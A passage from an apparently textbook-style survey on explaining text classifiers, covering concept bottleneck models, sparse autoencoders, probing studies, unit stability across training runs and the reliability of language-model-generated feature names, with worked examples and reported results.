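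Correcting a model through its features can be useful even when nobody knows what the features mean. Ranjbar and colleagues froze their toxicity classifier and learned a multiplier for each feature and label, without using any feature names. This made the classifier less sensitive to identity terms. Swapping one identity group for another changed the toxicity logit by an average of 0.448 before the correction and 0.236 after it, while F1 fell from 0.708 to 0.698. However, the correction doesn't give people a reason why their comments were flagged.

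### A new model rather than an explanation of the old one

A bottleneck model explains only its own decisions. If a platform's RoBERTa classifier removed a headline last week, a newly trained bottleneck can't explain the removal to the journalist, because it may assign the same label for different reasons. For example, SCBM and XLM-RoBERTa-large scored similarly on GermEval, although SCBM classified posts through adjectives and XLM-RoBERTa-large had no such restriction. Training the bottleneck to imitate the old classifier's labels would make the two models agree more often, but it wouldn't show that they use the same features.

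Ranjbar and colleagues tested a version that freezes an already trained classifier's network and learns only the feature modules and a new final part. On GoEmotions, its macro-F1 was 0.509, much closer to the unconstrained classifier's 0.523 than the 0.459 of the version trained end to end. The features come from the original classifier's representations, but the new final part replaces the original one. Its explanations apply to the original classifier's past decisions only if both final parts use those representations in the same way. A platform that wants explanations from a bottleneck therefore has to let the bottleneck make the decisions and accept its errors.

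## Can features be discovered first and named afterwards?

Computing a concept activation vector requires examples of an already named feature, and most bottleneck models start from a list of such features. Neither approach helps when a classifier depends on a feature nobody thought of. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*. They trained a version of the language model Pythia to sort news stories into four topics, and it classified a report of Lithuania's Olympic basketball victory over the United States as "World" instead of "Sports". When they broke the model's representation of the story into units, they found three active ones. Two were typical of sports stories. The third was typical of world news and responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", the news agency's credit between the headline and the text.

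An editor listing features for news topics would be unlikely to include a repeated agency credit. Researchers can discover such cues by finding patterns in a classifier's representations and then naming them, even if the classifier is already in use. The basketball story still needs a check, because "Lithuania" and "United States" could also suggest world news. Deleting the credit and running the classifier again would show whether the credit affected the label.

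### Directions and clusters

ConceptSHAP, from 2020, is an early discovery method. LIBERTy tested it with predefined features, but the original version learns its own directions in representation space. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, describe how it works:

1. The classifier turns a text into a representation r. For each learned direction c, a program computes r·c and sets small values to zero.
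2. A small network converts these few values back into a full representation, r̂.
3. The rest of the classifier chooses a label from r̂ instead of r.

Training adjusts the directions and the small network until the labels match the original ones. Extra terms keep each direction close to real examples and different from the other directions. ConceptSHAP also introduced a completeness score, which measures how well the classifier's predictions can be reproduced from the discovered directions alone. Recovery accuracy is a simple measure of the same property. It is the share of texts whose label stays the same when r̂ replaces r. If 970 of 1,000 texts keep their label, recovery accuracy is 97%.

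A complete set of directions can still include some that don't affect the prediction. Zhao and colleagues imagine a review that calls a film "a hot mess". A method might discover a "weather" direction because "hot" often appears next to "mess", although removing that direction wouldn't change the prediction. Their method, HI-Concept, therefore removes directions at random during training and rewards large changes in the output. With ten directions for Llama-7B on news topics, removing one HI-Concept direction changed recovery accuracy by 27.79 points on average, compared with 2.83 for ConceptSHAP.

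That comparison overstates HI-Concept's advantage. ConceptSHAP had recovered only 17% of Llama's labels, compared with 82% for HI-Concept, so it had little accuracy to lose. Principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data in fewer numbers, is a better comparison. It recovered 85% of the labels, but removing one of its components changed recovery accuracy by only 0.03 points. A set of directions can therefore be fairly complete without any single direction mattering much.

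Yu and colleagues look for clusters instead of directions. For film reviews, their method, LACOAT, takes up to 20 occurrences of each common word and groups them all into 400 clusters by their representations. A separate classifier then assigns the most influential words of a new text to these clusters. In one negative review, the most influential word was in a cluster of positive and negative comparatives and superlatives at the start of the network, and in a cluster of mainly negative adjectives and adverbs in the middle. Manipulating the most important cluster in the representation changed the prediction in up to 46% of cases.

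Each occurrence of a word belongs to only one cluster, which is a limitation when the word does several things at once. In the kitchen headline, for example, "stunned" both exaggerates and expresses an emotion.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lets several units be active at once. It consists of two simple steps:

z = σ(W_enc r + b_enc)

r̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first step, the encoder, turns the representation r into a longer list of unit values, z. The function σ sets most of them to zero. The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the representation as a weighted sum of directions. Each column of W_dec is one unit's direction, and the unit's value is the weight. Training sets the matrices W and the constants b.

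Suppose a representation has two numbers and the SAE has three units, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A text represented as (1.2, 1.6) could be 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or twice the third. Training favours the second solution because it needs only one active unit. If the representations of many texts lie along (0.6, 0.8), the third unit may correspond to a property that neither number represents alone.

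The original training method minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the unit values:

‖r − r̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

A larger λ leaves fewer units active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. A newer version, TopK, keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the others to zero, so it doesn't need this penalty.

None of this requires labelled examples of sarcasm or exaggeration. The units get their names only afterwards, and a name may be wrong.

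### Fitting the units to one classifier

An ordinary SAE has to reconstruct everything in a representation, including information the classifier never uses. Le Bail and colleagues therefore developed ClassifSAE, which adds two parts to a TopK SAE. They train it on the classifier's dataset, using one representation per text, taken from the token where the model gathers the information for its decision.

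The first addition is a classifier head, a single linear layer that takes only a chosen subset of the units as input. It learns to predict the original classifier's label, even when that label was wrong. This pushes information relevant to the decision into the subset, while the remaining units help reconstruct everything else. After training, the researchers keep only the subset as the explanation.

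The second addition is a sparsity term that stops units from responding to nearly every text. TopK limits how many units are active for one text, but the same few units could be active for all of them. ClassifSAE processes 500 texts at a time and lets each unit be active for 10% of them, or 50 texts, without a penalty. If a unit is active for 120 texts, its 70 weakest values count towards the penalty:

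sparsity term = sum, over all units, of the values outside each unit's 50 largest

The complete training objective is:

0.01 × reconstruction loss + 1 × label loss + 0.01 × sparsity term

Le Bail and colleagues tested ClassifSAE on AG News, IMDB film reviews, and two collections of tweets labelled for offensiveness and sentiment. They compared it with ConceptSHAP, HI-Concept, an ordinary TopK SAE, and independent component analysis (ICA), an older method for separating mixed signals. They explained seven models, from BERT to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and set every method to find 20 directions or units.

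To measure influence, they set one unit to zero in the reconstruction and counted how often the label changed. They counted only texts that had activated the unit, since a rare unit would otherwise look unimportant. To measure coherence, they used a separate model's sentence embeddings to compare the texts that activate the same unit. A coherence of 0 means these texts are no more alike than random pairs, and 1 means they are one standard deviation more alike. The table gives averages over the seven models and four datasets.

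| Method | Recovery accuracy | Labels changed by removing one unit or direction | Coherence | Share of texts that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 98.2% | 3.1% | 0.02 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8% | 3.4% | 0.28 | 32% |
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 21.0% | 0.12 | 51% |
| TopK SAE | 94.9% | 6.9% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 13.4% | 0.41 | 9% |

ClassifSAE's units are the most coherent, and removing one changes the label about twice as often as with an ordinary SAE. HI-Concept's directions have more influence, but each is active for about half of all texts, which makes the directions hard to name specifically. ClassifSAE was also much faster to train, taking 14 minutes for Llama on AG News compared with 84 for HI-Concept, because it doesn't run the language model during training.

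The averages hide large differences. On film reviews, removing one ClassifSAE unit changed 22% of Llama's labels but only 2% of those from GPT-J, another language model. A small effect may mean that two units do the same job, so one makes up for the loss of the other. Le Bail and colleagues examined this for Pythia on AG News by removing more and more of the units associated with each topic. With ClassifSAE, accuracy fell steadily. With the ordinary SAE, it fell less at first, and the drop matched ClassifSAE's only when all of a topic's units were gone, as one would expect if the units overlapped.

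The coherence measure suits topics better than style. Sentence embeddings mainly reflect content, so a unit that detected sarcasm perfectly would probably still score badly, because sarcasm can occur in comments about politics, sport or the weather. The results on film reviews are consistent with this. The texts that activate a ClassifSAE unit had an average similarity of 0.30 to 0.31, barely more than the 0.30 for ICA, whose components are active for every review. On news topics the difference was much larger, with 0.14 to 0.16 for ClassifSAE and 0.06 to 0.07 for ICA.

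### Effects created by the reconstruction

When researchers remove a unit in this way, the classifier receives a rebuilt representation instead of its own. They are therefore testing a surrogate made up of the discovered units, the reconstruction and the rest of the classifier. Even if the surrogate gives the same labels as the original classifier, it can make the units appear more influential than they are.

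Suppose a film-review classifier looks only at the first number in its representation, the amount of criticism, and ignores the second, the amount of weather vocabulary. In the available reviews the two numbers are always equal, because "hot" appears only in "hot mess". Let a be the value of a discovered criticism unit and w that of a weather unit. Three formulas can then rebuild the first number perfectly. For a review with a = w = 1, they give:

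| Formula for the first number | Nothing removed | Criticism removed | Weather removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| w | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4a − 3w | 1 | −3 | 4 |

Recovery accuracy is 100% for all three formulas, but only the first gives the right answer about weather. A method that rewards large effects would rank the third highest. HI-Concept's reward is used to train both the directions and the network that rebuilds the representation, so training can increase a direction's measured effect without finding anything more important in the classifier.

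One of Le Bail and colleagues' results looks suspicious in this light. For DeBERTa on AG News, HI-Concept recovered 99.9% of the labels, but removing a single active direction changed 81% of them on average. About five of the 20 directions were active for each text. The decision might depend on all five, but the same pattern would appear if the reconstruction failed whenever one value was missing.

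ClassifSAE doesn't reward large effects directly, but it also measures influence through a reconstruction. Its decoder is a weighted sum, which offers no protection because all three formulas above are weighted sums too. Rewriting the text is a better check because the original classifier can process the new version without a surrogate. For example, adding a mention of hot weather to a mild review would leave this classifier's output unchanged.

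### Finding units with paired sentences

Researchers who already know which linguistic feature they want can search for it among the units of an SAE. *LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) did this for 145 phenomena from linguistics textbooks, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. The researchers studied Llama 3.1 as a general language model, not as a classifier. For each phenomenon, they prepared 50 pairs of sentences. In each pair, only one sentence contained the phenomenon. For example, "My grandmother was a nurse" uses "be" as a linking verb, while "My grandmother worked as a nurse" doesn't.

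They score each unit on sufficiency, the probability that adding the phenomenon switches the unit on if it was off, and necessity, the probability that removing the phenomenon switches the unit off if it was on. The harmonic mean of these is high only if both are high. In English it averaged 0.82 for syntax, 0.79 for pragmatics, 0.78 for semantics and 0.75 for word formation, so figurative and pragmatic phenomena scored about as high as grammatical ones. These scores are probably optimistic because the researchers chose the best units using the same sentence pairs.

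The intervention results are less favourable. Jing and colleagues raised a unit's value to 10 or set it to zero while Llama generated text, and did the same with random units as a control. GPT-4o then judged whether the feature had become more or less prominent. Each cell gives the success rate for the chosen units, followed by the rate for the random units.

| Feature | Strengthening | Removal |
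|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12% / 4% | 48% / 44% |
| Linking verb | 52% / 24% | 48% / 40% |
| Causality | 32% / 20% | 40% / 36% |
| Simile | 72% / 52% | 48% / 52% |
| Politeness | 60% / 32% | 44% / 20% |

Politeness, a pragmatic feature, gave the clearest result both when its units were strengthened and when they were removed. Strengthening the simile units produced more similes, but removing them worked slightly less well than removing random units. With 50 outputs per feature, a gap of four percentage points is only two outputs, so the removal results for past tense and causality are also too close to interpret. Jing and colleagues still conclude that all the features had clear causal effects. Their combined score makes this easier to claim because it counts a removal effect in the wrong direction as half a positive effect.

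They suggest that other units compensate when one is missing. However, changing up to four simile or politeness units together in the same layer hardly increased the advantage over random units. Units in other layers could still compensate.

The English list includes hyperbole, metaphor and euphemism, but not sarcasm or irony. To explain a clickbait classifier, an analyst could run the hyperbole pairs through an SAE trained on that classifier, then remove the best unit and see whether the clickbait logit falls. This last step is needed because a unit that helps Llama write similes may not affect a classifier's label.

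### Units that expose errors and shortcuts

An SAE can have thousands of units, too many for anyone to read through. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that helps analysts decide which units to examine. The main example is a BERT classifier for AG News. The classifier represents each token with 768 numbers, and the SAE has 6,144 units, of which up to eight can be active for each token. Some units respond to sports statistics, others to hostages or Nintendo consoles.

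The analyst chooses a kind of error, such as science and technology articles that the classifier labels as business. For each unit, SAEfarer calculates what share of the articles that activate it are misclassified in this way. If 200 articles activate a unit and 50 of them have the error, the unit scores 25%. A unit that is active in only four articles could score 50% with two errors, so the analyst also needs to check how often the unit is active, which the tool displays.

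Kerrigan and colleagues show one unit associated with this confusion between technology and business. For some units of this kind, participants in a small pilot study found the classifier's mistakes understandable and couldn't tell from the short excerpts whether the classifier or the dataset's label was wrong. An article about a chip maker's profits, for instance, could reasonably belong to either topic. The ranking can therefore help an analyst find bad labels as well as bad predictions. It relies on correlation alone, and Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether a unit contributes to the error. It also treats weak and strong activations alike.

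*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* goes further and builds a new classifier from the units. It applies SAEs to four layers of the language model Gemma 2 and has another language model describe each unit. It keeps only the units whose descriptions accurately predict when the units are active. Logistic regression then classifies a document using each remaining unit's highest value in it. The result is a bottleneck model whose features are discovered rather than taken from a predefined list.

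Many of these features are too odd for anyone to have listed in advance. In peer reviews of scientific papers, one unit responds to double colons after bold section headings. It was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. Another responds to "seem" or "seems" in opinions about a paper, and was active in 59,993 human reviews and 1,133 machine-written ones. Every trained detector classified these reviews almost perfectly, which suggests that the dataset contains accidental giveaways. Someone who can read the units can decide whether a detector should rely on formatting.

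The table gives F1 scores for more varied texts, first from the same source as the training data and then from a different test collection. Both unit-based detectors use only units with good descriptions.

| Detector | Same source | Different collection |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of grammar, punctuation and similar features | 77.9 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned as a detector | 98.0 | 75.2 |
| Units from the fine-tuned detector | 96.8 | 75.4 |
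| Units from Gemma 2 before fine-tuning | 91.0 | 92.2 |

Like the fine-tuned detector itself, the units taken from it are strong on familiar texts and weak on new ones. The units that generalise best come from the original language model, so they explain a better detector but not the fine-tuned detector's decisions.

In one test of the explanations, a language model rewrote documents to remove one described feature at a time. The resulting changes in the verdict had a rank correlation with the units' calculated importance of 0.69 to 0.81 on peer reviews, but only 0.36 to 0.62 on the varied texts. In another test, a plain request to make machine-written documents sound more human changed at most 8.7% of the verdicts, while three rounds of rewriting with a list of the active units changed 60% to 100%. This suggests the lists cover most of what the detectors use, but they would be equally useful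 to someone trying to evade detection.

### Are the units better than ordinary probes?

If the units correspond to meaningful properties, a classifier built on them should need fewer examples and make fewer mistakes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or text written by ChatGPT. They selected up to 128 SAE units whose average values differed most between the two classes, trained a logistic regression on them, and compared it with five ordinary methods that used the model's representations directly.

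The probes built on units won on only 2.2% of the datasets. Adding them to the available methods did not improve performance on average when examples were scarce or one class was rare. They also did no better when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One unit detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the texts, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the unit didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A description such as "mentions of living rooms" would not have revealed that the unit missed the French phrase.

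An earlier study had reported a small advantage for SAE units. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by using each unit's highest value anywhere in the text, which raised the SAE units' share of wins to 19.6%. But when they also let the ordinary probes use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

The units did reveal problems in the datasets. One of the most useful units for telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing responded mainly to punctuation, which led the researchers to find that the machine-written texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. But they made the same discovery with an ordinary probe, by running it on a large collection of other texts and looking at the tokens it scored highest.

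These results favour an ordinary probe for detecting a known feature when labelled examples are available. They are less informative about finding unknown features. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* argues that the main benefit of units is interpretability rather than accuracy, and Kantamneni and colleagues don't present their results as a verdict on SAEs in general. They note that an ordinary probe yields one broad direction, whereas units can split a decision into several parts. In the ChatGPT task, this split could separate the full stops from genuine differences in style.

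The auditable detector may outscore the fine-tuned detector on new texts because it leaves the language model unchanged, not because it uses an SAE. The main comparison can't rule this out, since it doesn't include an ordinary probe on the unmodified Gemma 2. The high score therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the probing study.

### Would another run find the same units?

SAE training starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can produce different units. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. They counted a unit as recurring if another SAE had a unit with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). About 52% of the units recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Longer training reduced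 the share of these unstable units only to about 8%.

A second analyst with the same classifier and data could therefore explain the classifier with a different list of features. Le Bail and colleagues trained every ClassifSAE from a single random seed, so it isn't known how many of their 20 units would reappear with a different seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer some reassurance. Removing unstable units harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable units to compensate for their being active less often. The unstable units also aren't arbitrary, because together they cover much the same region of representation space in every run. Each run divides that region differently, just as a city map can use north and east as its axes or two diagonals. The researchers also pooled units from several runs and built a new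 SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the representations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

These reassurances may not apply to every text classifier. Unstable units tend to respond to surface forms such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. These details matter little on average for predicting the next word, but a detector of machine-written text can depend on brackets and colons. An analyst should therefore repeat the training and check whether the units behind an important decision reappear.

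Checking whether units recur from one run to the next can also reveal a failure that is not apparent from their descriptions. SAEs trained on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, still produced units with convincing descriptions, but few of those units recurred.

### Features that are not straight directions

An SAE assigns each unit one direction, but some features have a more complicated shape, such as the circle that language models use for the days of the week. Several units would each have to cover part of the circle, and none would correspond to "day of the week". Another training run could divide the circle at different points. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an argument from related work that such features allow several equally valid sets of units, so the units should depend somewhat on the random seed.

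Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, return to clusters instead of using straight directions. They compress the representations of 100,000 tokens with a method that preserves which tokens are close together, then look for dense regions of any shape. Tokens can belong to a region to varying degrees. A language model labelled about 45% of the regions found in Llama 3.1 as syntactic and 46% as semantic, so some may well match linguistic features.

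This flexibility has drawbacks. The regions covered a median of only 45% of the tokens, and coverage fell from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones, which are closer to the classifier's decision. Specht and colleagues use the regions to compare layers and language models, not to explain labels. An analyst can subtract one unit from an SAE's weighted sum and see how the logit changes, but a curved region has no single direction to subtract. Testing whether the classifier uses a region would require another method, such as moving a text's representation from one region to another or rewriting the text itself.

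## Do the names of the features mean what readers take them to mean?

A unit or a bottleneck score explains a decision only when it has a name, and the name can be wrong even if the classifier depends on the unit. Suppose a moderation model relies on a unit that an analyst has called "sarcasm". The unit might respond to quotation marks, which writers often put around words they are mocking. It might detect one kind of sarcasm and miss the rest. Or it might track whatever the model labels abusive, in which case saying that a comment was flagged for sarcasm only restates that the model labeled it abusive.

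Reading the texts that activate a unit reveals some of these errors, but not the cases the unit misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are sarcastic, and a unit named "sarcasm" is active for 20 comments, 18 of them sarcastic. Anyone who reads those 20 comments will find the name convincing. But the unit misses the other 82 sarcastic comments. Of the comments that don't activate it, 8.4% are sarcastic, compared with 10% of all comments, so a moderator learns almost nothing when the unit is inactive.

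### Writing the names first

Researchers can avoid guessing at names by writing them first and building a representation around them. Patel, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Style Embeddings via Prompting LLMs*, did this for writing style. Their model, LISA, turns a text into 768 numbers between 0 and 1. Each number estimates the probability that a statement such as "The author is being polite" is true of the text. No existing collection of texts had so many style labels, so they generated the labels with GPT-3:

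1. GPT-3 described 10,000 Reddit posts in response to 93 prompts, most of which asked about a single property, such as figurative language.
2. A second prompt rewrote the descriptions as short sentences starting with "The author". This produced almost 1.3 million different statements.
3. A smaller model learned to predict whether a given statement applied to a given post.
4. The researchers chose 768 statements, leaving out near-duplicates and statements that applied to very few or very many authors.

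Patel and colleagues trained the smaller model on GPT-3's uncorrected descriptions, then compared its scores with human judgements on 21 datasets. The average rank correlation was 0.34, but it varied greatly between properties.

| Property | Correlation with human judgements |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 0.79 |
| Informal language, two datasets | 0.60 and 0.20 |
| Offensive language | 0.40 |
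| Hate speech | 0.23 |
| Incorrect grammar, two datasets | 0.08 and 0.02 |
| Simple language, two datasets | 0.04 and 0.05 |

A reader who sees "The author uses simple language" in an explanation has no way of knowing that this score is close to meaningless.

Patel and colleagues also inspected the 20 highest scores for each of 100 texts. In 10% of cases, the text lacked the property or had the opposite one. Another 6% came from accidental correlations. For example, "The author uses two exclamation marks" scored 1.00 for a post in capital letters that contained no exclamation marks. In 2% of cases, the score reflected content rather than style, so "The author is cautious" could score high because a text contained the word "caution". These rates cover only high scores, so they don't show how often LISA misses a property that is present.

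### Asking questions instead

Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, ask a language model yes-or-no questions instead of using a trained scorer. Each answer becomes one number in the representation, 1 for yes and 0 for no. They developed the method, QA-Emb, to predict brain activity in people listening to stories. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, such as "Does the sentence describe a physical action?", and smaller language models answered them. For one listener, 29 of the questions predicted brain activity slightly better than an older set of 985 interpretable features.

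Each feature is named by a question, and the name is accurate only if the language model answers that question correctly. Benara and colleagues tested the models on 54 datasets with known answers and found fairly high accuracy on average. Accuracy was lowest for "Is the input about math research?", at close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models answered "yes" for most of the texts that should have received a "no", which came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry. Readers would have little reason to doubt these answers because the question looks easy.

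Asking a language model thousands of questions about every text is also expensive. In *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated that asking 10,000 questions about 8.8 million passages would cost $244,551. They trained small classifiers that reproduced 96% of the language model's answers and cut the cost to about $41.

They also made the questions more specific by contrasting groups of texts. If the target group is whales and dolphins, "Does it live in water?" is too broad because the answer is also yes for sharks. "Does the animal use echolocation to navigate and hunt?" separates the target group from sharks, giraffes and eagles.

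The resulting lists are too long for anyone to read, so Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, arrange the questions in four levels, from 213 broad questions to 13,914 specific ones. They divide 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters and split these three more times. For each cluster, GPT-4o-mini writes questions that should get "yes" for texts inside it and "no" for texts outside. The model then answers each question for 100 texts, and a small network learns to predict the answers from an ordinary embedding, so the answers still come from an opaque representation even though the questions are readable.

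Each specific question has a broader "parent" question that can replace it in an explanation. To choose the parent, a program turns the questions into statements and uses another model to estimate which broader statement the specific one implies. The third level had a rank correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of sentence similarity, the same as the fourth level, which has four times as many questions. The first level reached 0.67, and the best ordinary embedding in the comparison reached 0.86.

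For many pairs of levels, just over two-thirds of the specific questions had an estimated probability above 50% of implying the broader one. The remaining substitutions may change the meaning. In one published example, "Is the information provided related to health or medical conditions?" becomes "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" An article about hospital waiting times would probably get "yes" for the first and "no" for the second. In the same example, the model rates the search query "what level is blood pressure too low" as likely to be used in academic settings or coursework, which few readers would accept.

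The representation worked best when any estimated probability above 0.3 counted as "yes". Oda and colleagues warn that too low a threshold can produce a "yes" where a person would say "no". They measured the effort of reading an explanation by counting the questions involved, and they acknowledge that the questions still need fuller human evaluation.

### Agreement beyond chance

Social scientists typically test whether a definition is clear by having several people use it to label the same texts independently, then measuring how often they agree. The raw percentage of agreement can be misleading when a feature is rare, because two people who almost always answer "no" will agree on most texts even if they interpret the definition differently.

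Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two moderators label 100 comments for sarcasm:

| | Second moderator: sarcastic | Second moderator: sincere |
|---|---|---|
| **First moderator: sarcastic** | 10 | 10 |
| **First moderator: sincere** | 10 | 70 |

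The two moderators agree on 80 of the 100 comments. Each calls 20% of the comments sarcastic, so by chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. Correcting for chance gives κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.38. Of the 30 comments that at least one moderator calls sarcastic, both call only 10 sarcastic.

Sun and colleagues' imitator reproduced 96% of a language model's answers, but this figure needs the same correction for chance agreement. If both the language model and its imitator had answered "yes" 5% of the time, chance agreement would be 90.5% and κ only 0.58. Even perfect imitation of a language model wouldn't show that people would give the same answers.

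### Two tests for a named feature

*Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement* (Wang, Xu and Yang, 2026) proposes two tests that every named feature should pass. First, two independent annotators given only the definition must reach a κ of at least 0.70. Second, the feature must be distinct from the label, as measured by the correlation between the two. For example, "mentions sports terminology" is easy to apply but explains almost nothing about why a classifier labelled an article "sports".

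Their method, LFD, searches for features that pass:

1. A language model, Grok 4, sees pairs of similar texts with opposite labels and proposes features that could explain the difference. Some are patterns that a program can search for, such as "contains a final game score". Others are reading rules, such as "invokes a statute without giving a personal narrative".
2. Two other language models, from OpenAI and DeepSeek, apply each definition separately. LFD discards the feature if their κ is below 0.70.
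3. LFD keeps a remaining feature only if it improves predictions beyond what the accepted features already achieve. Once one near-copy of the label is on the list, another adds nothing.

Under some assumptions, a κ of 0.70 also limits how often each annotator can be wrong. Suppose half the texts have the feature, and both annotators make errors independently at the same rate, η. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the observed agreement is (1 − η)² + η². Chance agreement is 0.5, so κ = (1 − 2η)². With κ = 0.70, each annotator is wrong about 8% of the time. However, if the annotators share misunderstandings, they can agree often even when their error rate is high.

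Wang and colleagues compared LFD with Text Bottleneck Models, in which a single language model proposes the features and scores them. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies for the two labels, so guessing scores 0.5. The last column gives the results of a logistic regression on an ordinary embedding.

| Task | LFD | Text Bottleneck Model | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tasks | 0.708 | 0.707 | 0.790 |
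| Sports news | 0.885 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| Deceptive reviews | 0.600 | 0.605 | 0.870 |
| Sarcasm | 0.575 | 0.705 | 0.750 |

The two interpretable methods tie on average, but the bottleneck's result for sports depends on a feature that nearly restates the label. "Mention of athlete or sports team" had a correlation of 0.94 with the label and scored 0.972 by itself. On four of the ten tasks, the bottleneck had at least one feature with a correlation above 0.60. LFD's highest correlation was 0.59, even though the researchers had switched off the correlation test to see whether the rest of the method would keep features distinct from the label.

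The correlation test misses some obvious paraphrases of the label. On the sarcasm task, none of the bottleneck's features had a correlation above 0.60, but they included "mock sincerity" and "subtle irony", which human raters gave the lowest possible score for independence from the label. A paraphrase can correlate weakly with the label because the language model applies it badly. The test could also wrongly flag a legitimate cue that correlates strongly with the label in one dataset. Evaluators therefore need to compare each feature's meaning with the label's, as well as measure the correlation.

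### What people agree on

For two of the tasks, Wang and colleagues recruited 194 people to apply the features themselves. At least three people labelled the same 25 texts for each feature. The table gives the average κ.

| Task | Who is compared | LFD | Text Bottleneck Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Two people | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Sarcasm | Language model and majority of people | 0.99 | 0.26 |
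| Science and technology news | Two people | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Science and technology news | Language model and majority of people | 0.84 | 0.43 |

LFD's features are clearly easier to apply, but the averages combine searchable patterns with reading rules. For five reading rules from the news task, the average κ was 0.75 between the two language models but only 0.39 among people. The latter is below the 0.45 for the bottleneck's features, so LFD's advantage on this task probably comes mainly from the searchable patterns. Five rules are a small sample, but they suggest that two language models can agree on how to apply a definition that people find unclear.

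The κ of 0.27 roughly indicates how much people agree about sarcasm. The bottleneck used six features for this task, including "mock sincerity", "subtle irony", "exaggerated emotional tone" and "emotional inconsistency". If people answered "yes" for 20% of the texts, a κ of 0.27 would mean that two of them agreed on about 77 texts out of 100, compared with 68 by chance. Two language models agreed even less, with a κ of 0.18. The raters judged features of sarcasm rather than sarcasm itself, so agreement on the question "Is this sarcastic?" could be higher.

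LFD's clearer features did little better than guessing at detecting sarcasm, with a balanced accuracy of 0.575. People applied the more predictive features inconsistently, and those features came close to restating the label. A moderator who cites "mock sincerity" as the reason for a decision can thus expect a colleague with the same definition to disagree fairly often. Wang and colleagues accept this limit of LFD and recommend it for tasks that explicit rules can capture.

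### Naming a unit from its top examples

An SAE unit has no definition for annotators to test until one is written. Researchers usually run a large collection of texts through the model and save the passages that activate the unit most strongly. They give these passages, with the most active tokens marked, to a language model, which generates a description of what the passages have in common. If the tokens are "Internet", "computer" and "networks", the description might be "terminology related to computer networks". Another language model uses this description to predict how active the unit will be on other texts, and a program compares the predictions with the real values.

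A unit's description depends on which passages the language model is given. If sarcastic comments with quotation marks activate a unit most strongly, the model could name it after the sarcasm or the punctuation, and both names would fit those passages. The top passages also can't show which text fails to activate the unit, so a unit described as detecting mentions of living rooms could miss them in French.

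In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often units fail to activate on texts that should activate them. For each unit, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated the unit and asked for ten similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of the new passages that also activate the unit.

The test used an SAE with about a million units, trained on the language model Gemma 2. Of 1,347 units whose descriptions predicted their activity well, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the passages they should have detected, and 23 had 0.2 or less. A blind check suggests that flaws in the new passages did not cause these misses. People judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a unit indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

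One known cause is that a specific unit can activate in place of a general one. For example, a "math" unit may not activate on a passage about algebra because an "algebra" unit is already active. This may be why average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 units to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with a million. Adding units can make the names more specific but less reliable as tests for the properties they describe.

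Tian and colleagues left the descriptions out of the prompt, so sensitivity measures how consistently a unit responds to texts like its examples, not whether its name is right. When they included descriptions in early experiments, the new passages activated the units less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general. A reader who relies only on a unit's name can therefore expect the unit to miss more of the texts that fit it. The researchers also excluded rare units and units that needed a longer context, which removed 79% of the units in SAEs of this size. A unit for sarcasm could easily be among those excluded, because sarcasm often depends on an earlier remark.

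### Can a program tell whether a unit is readable?

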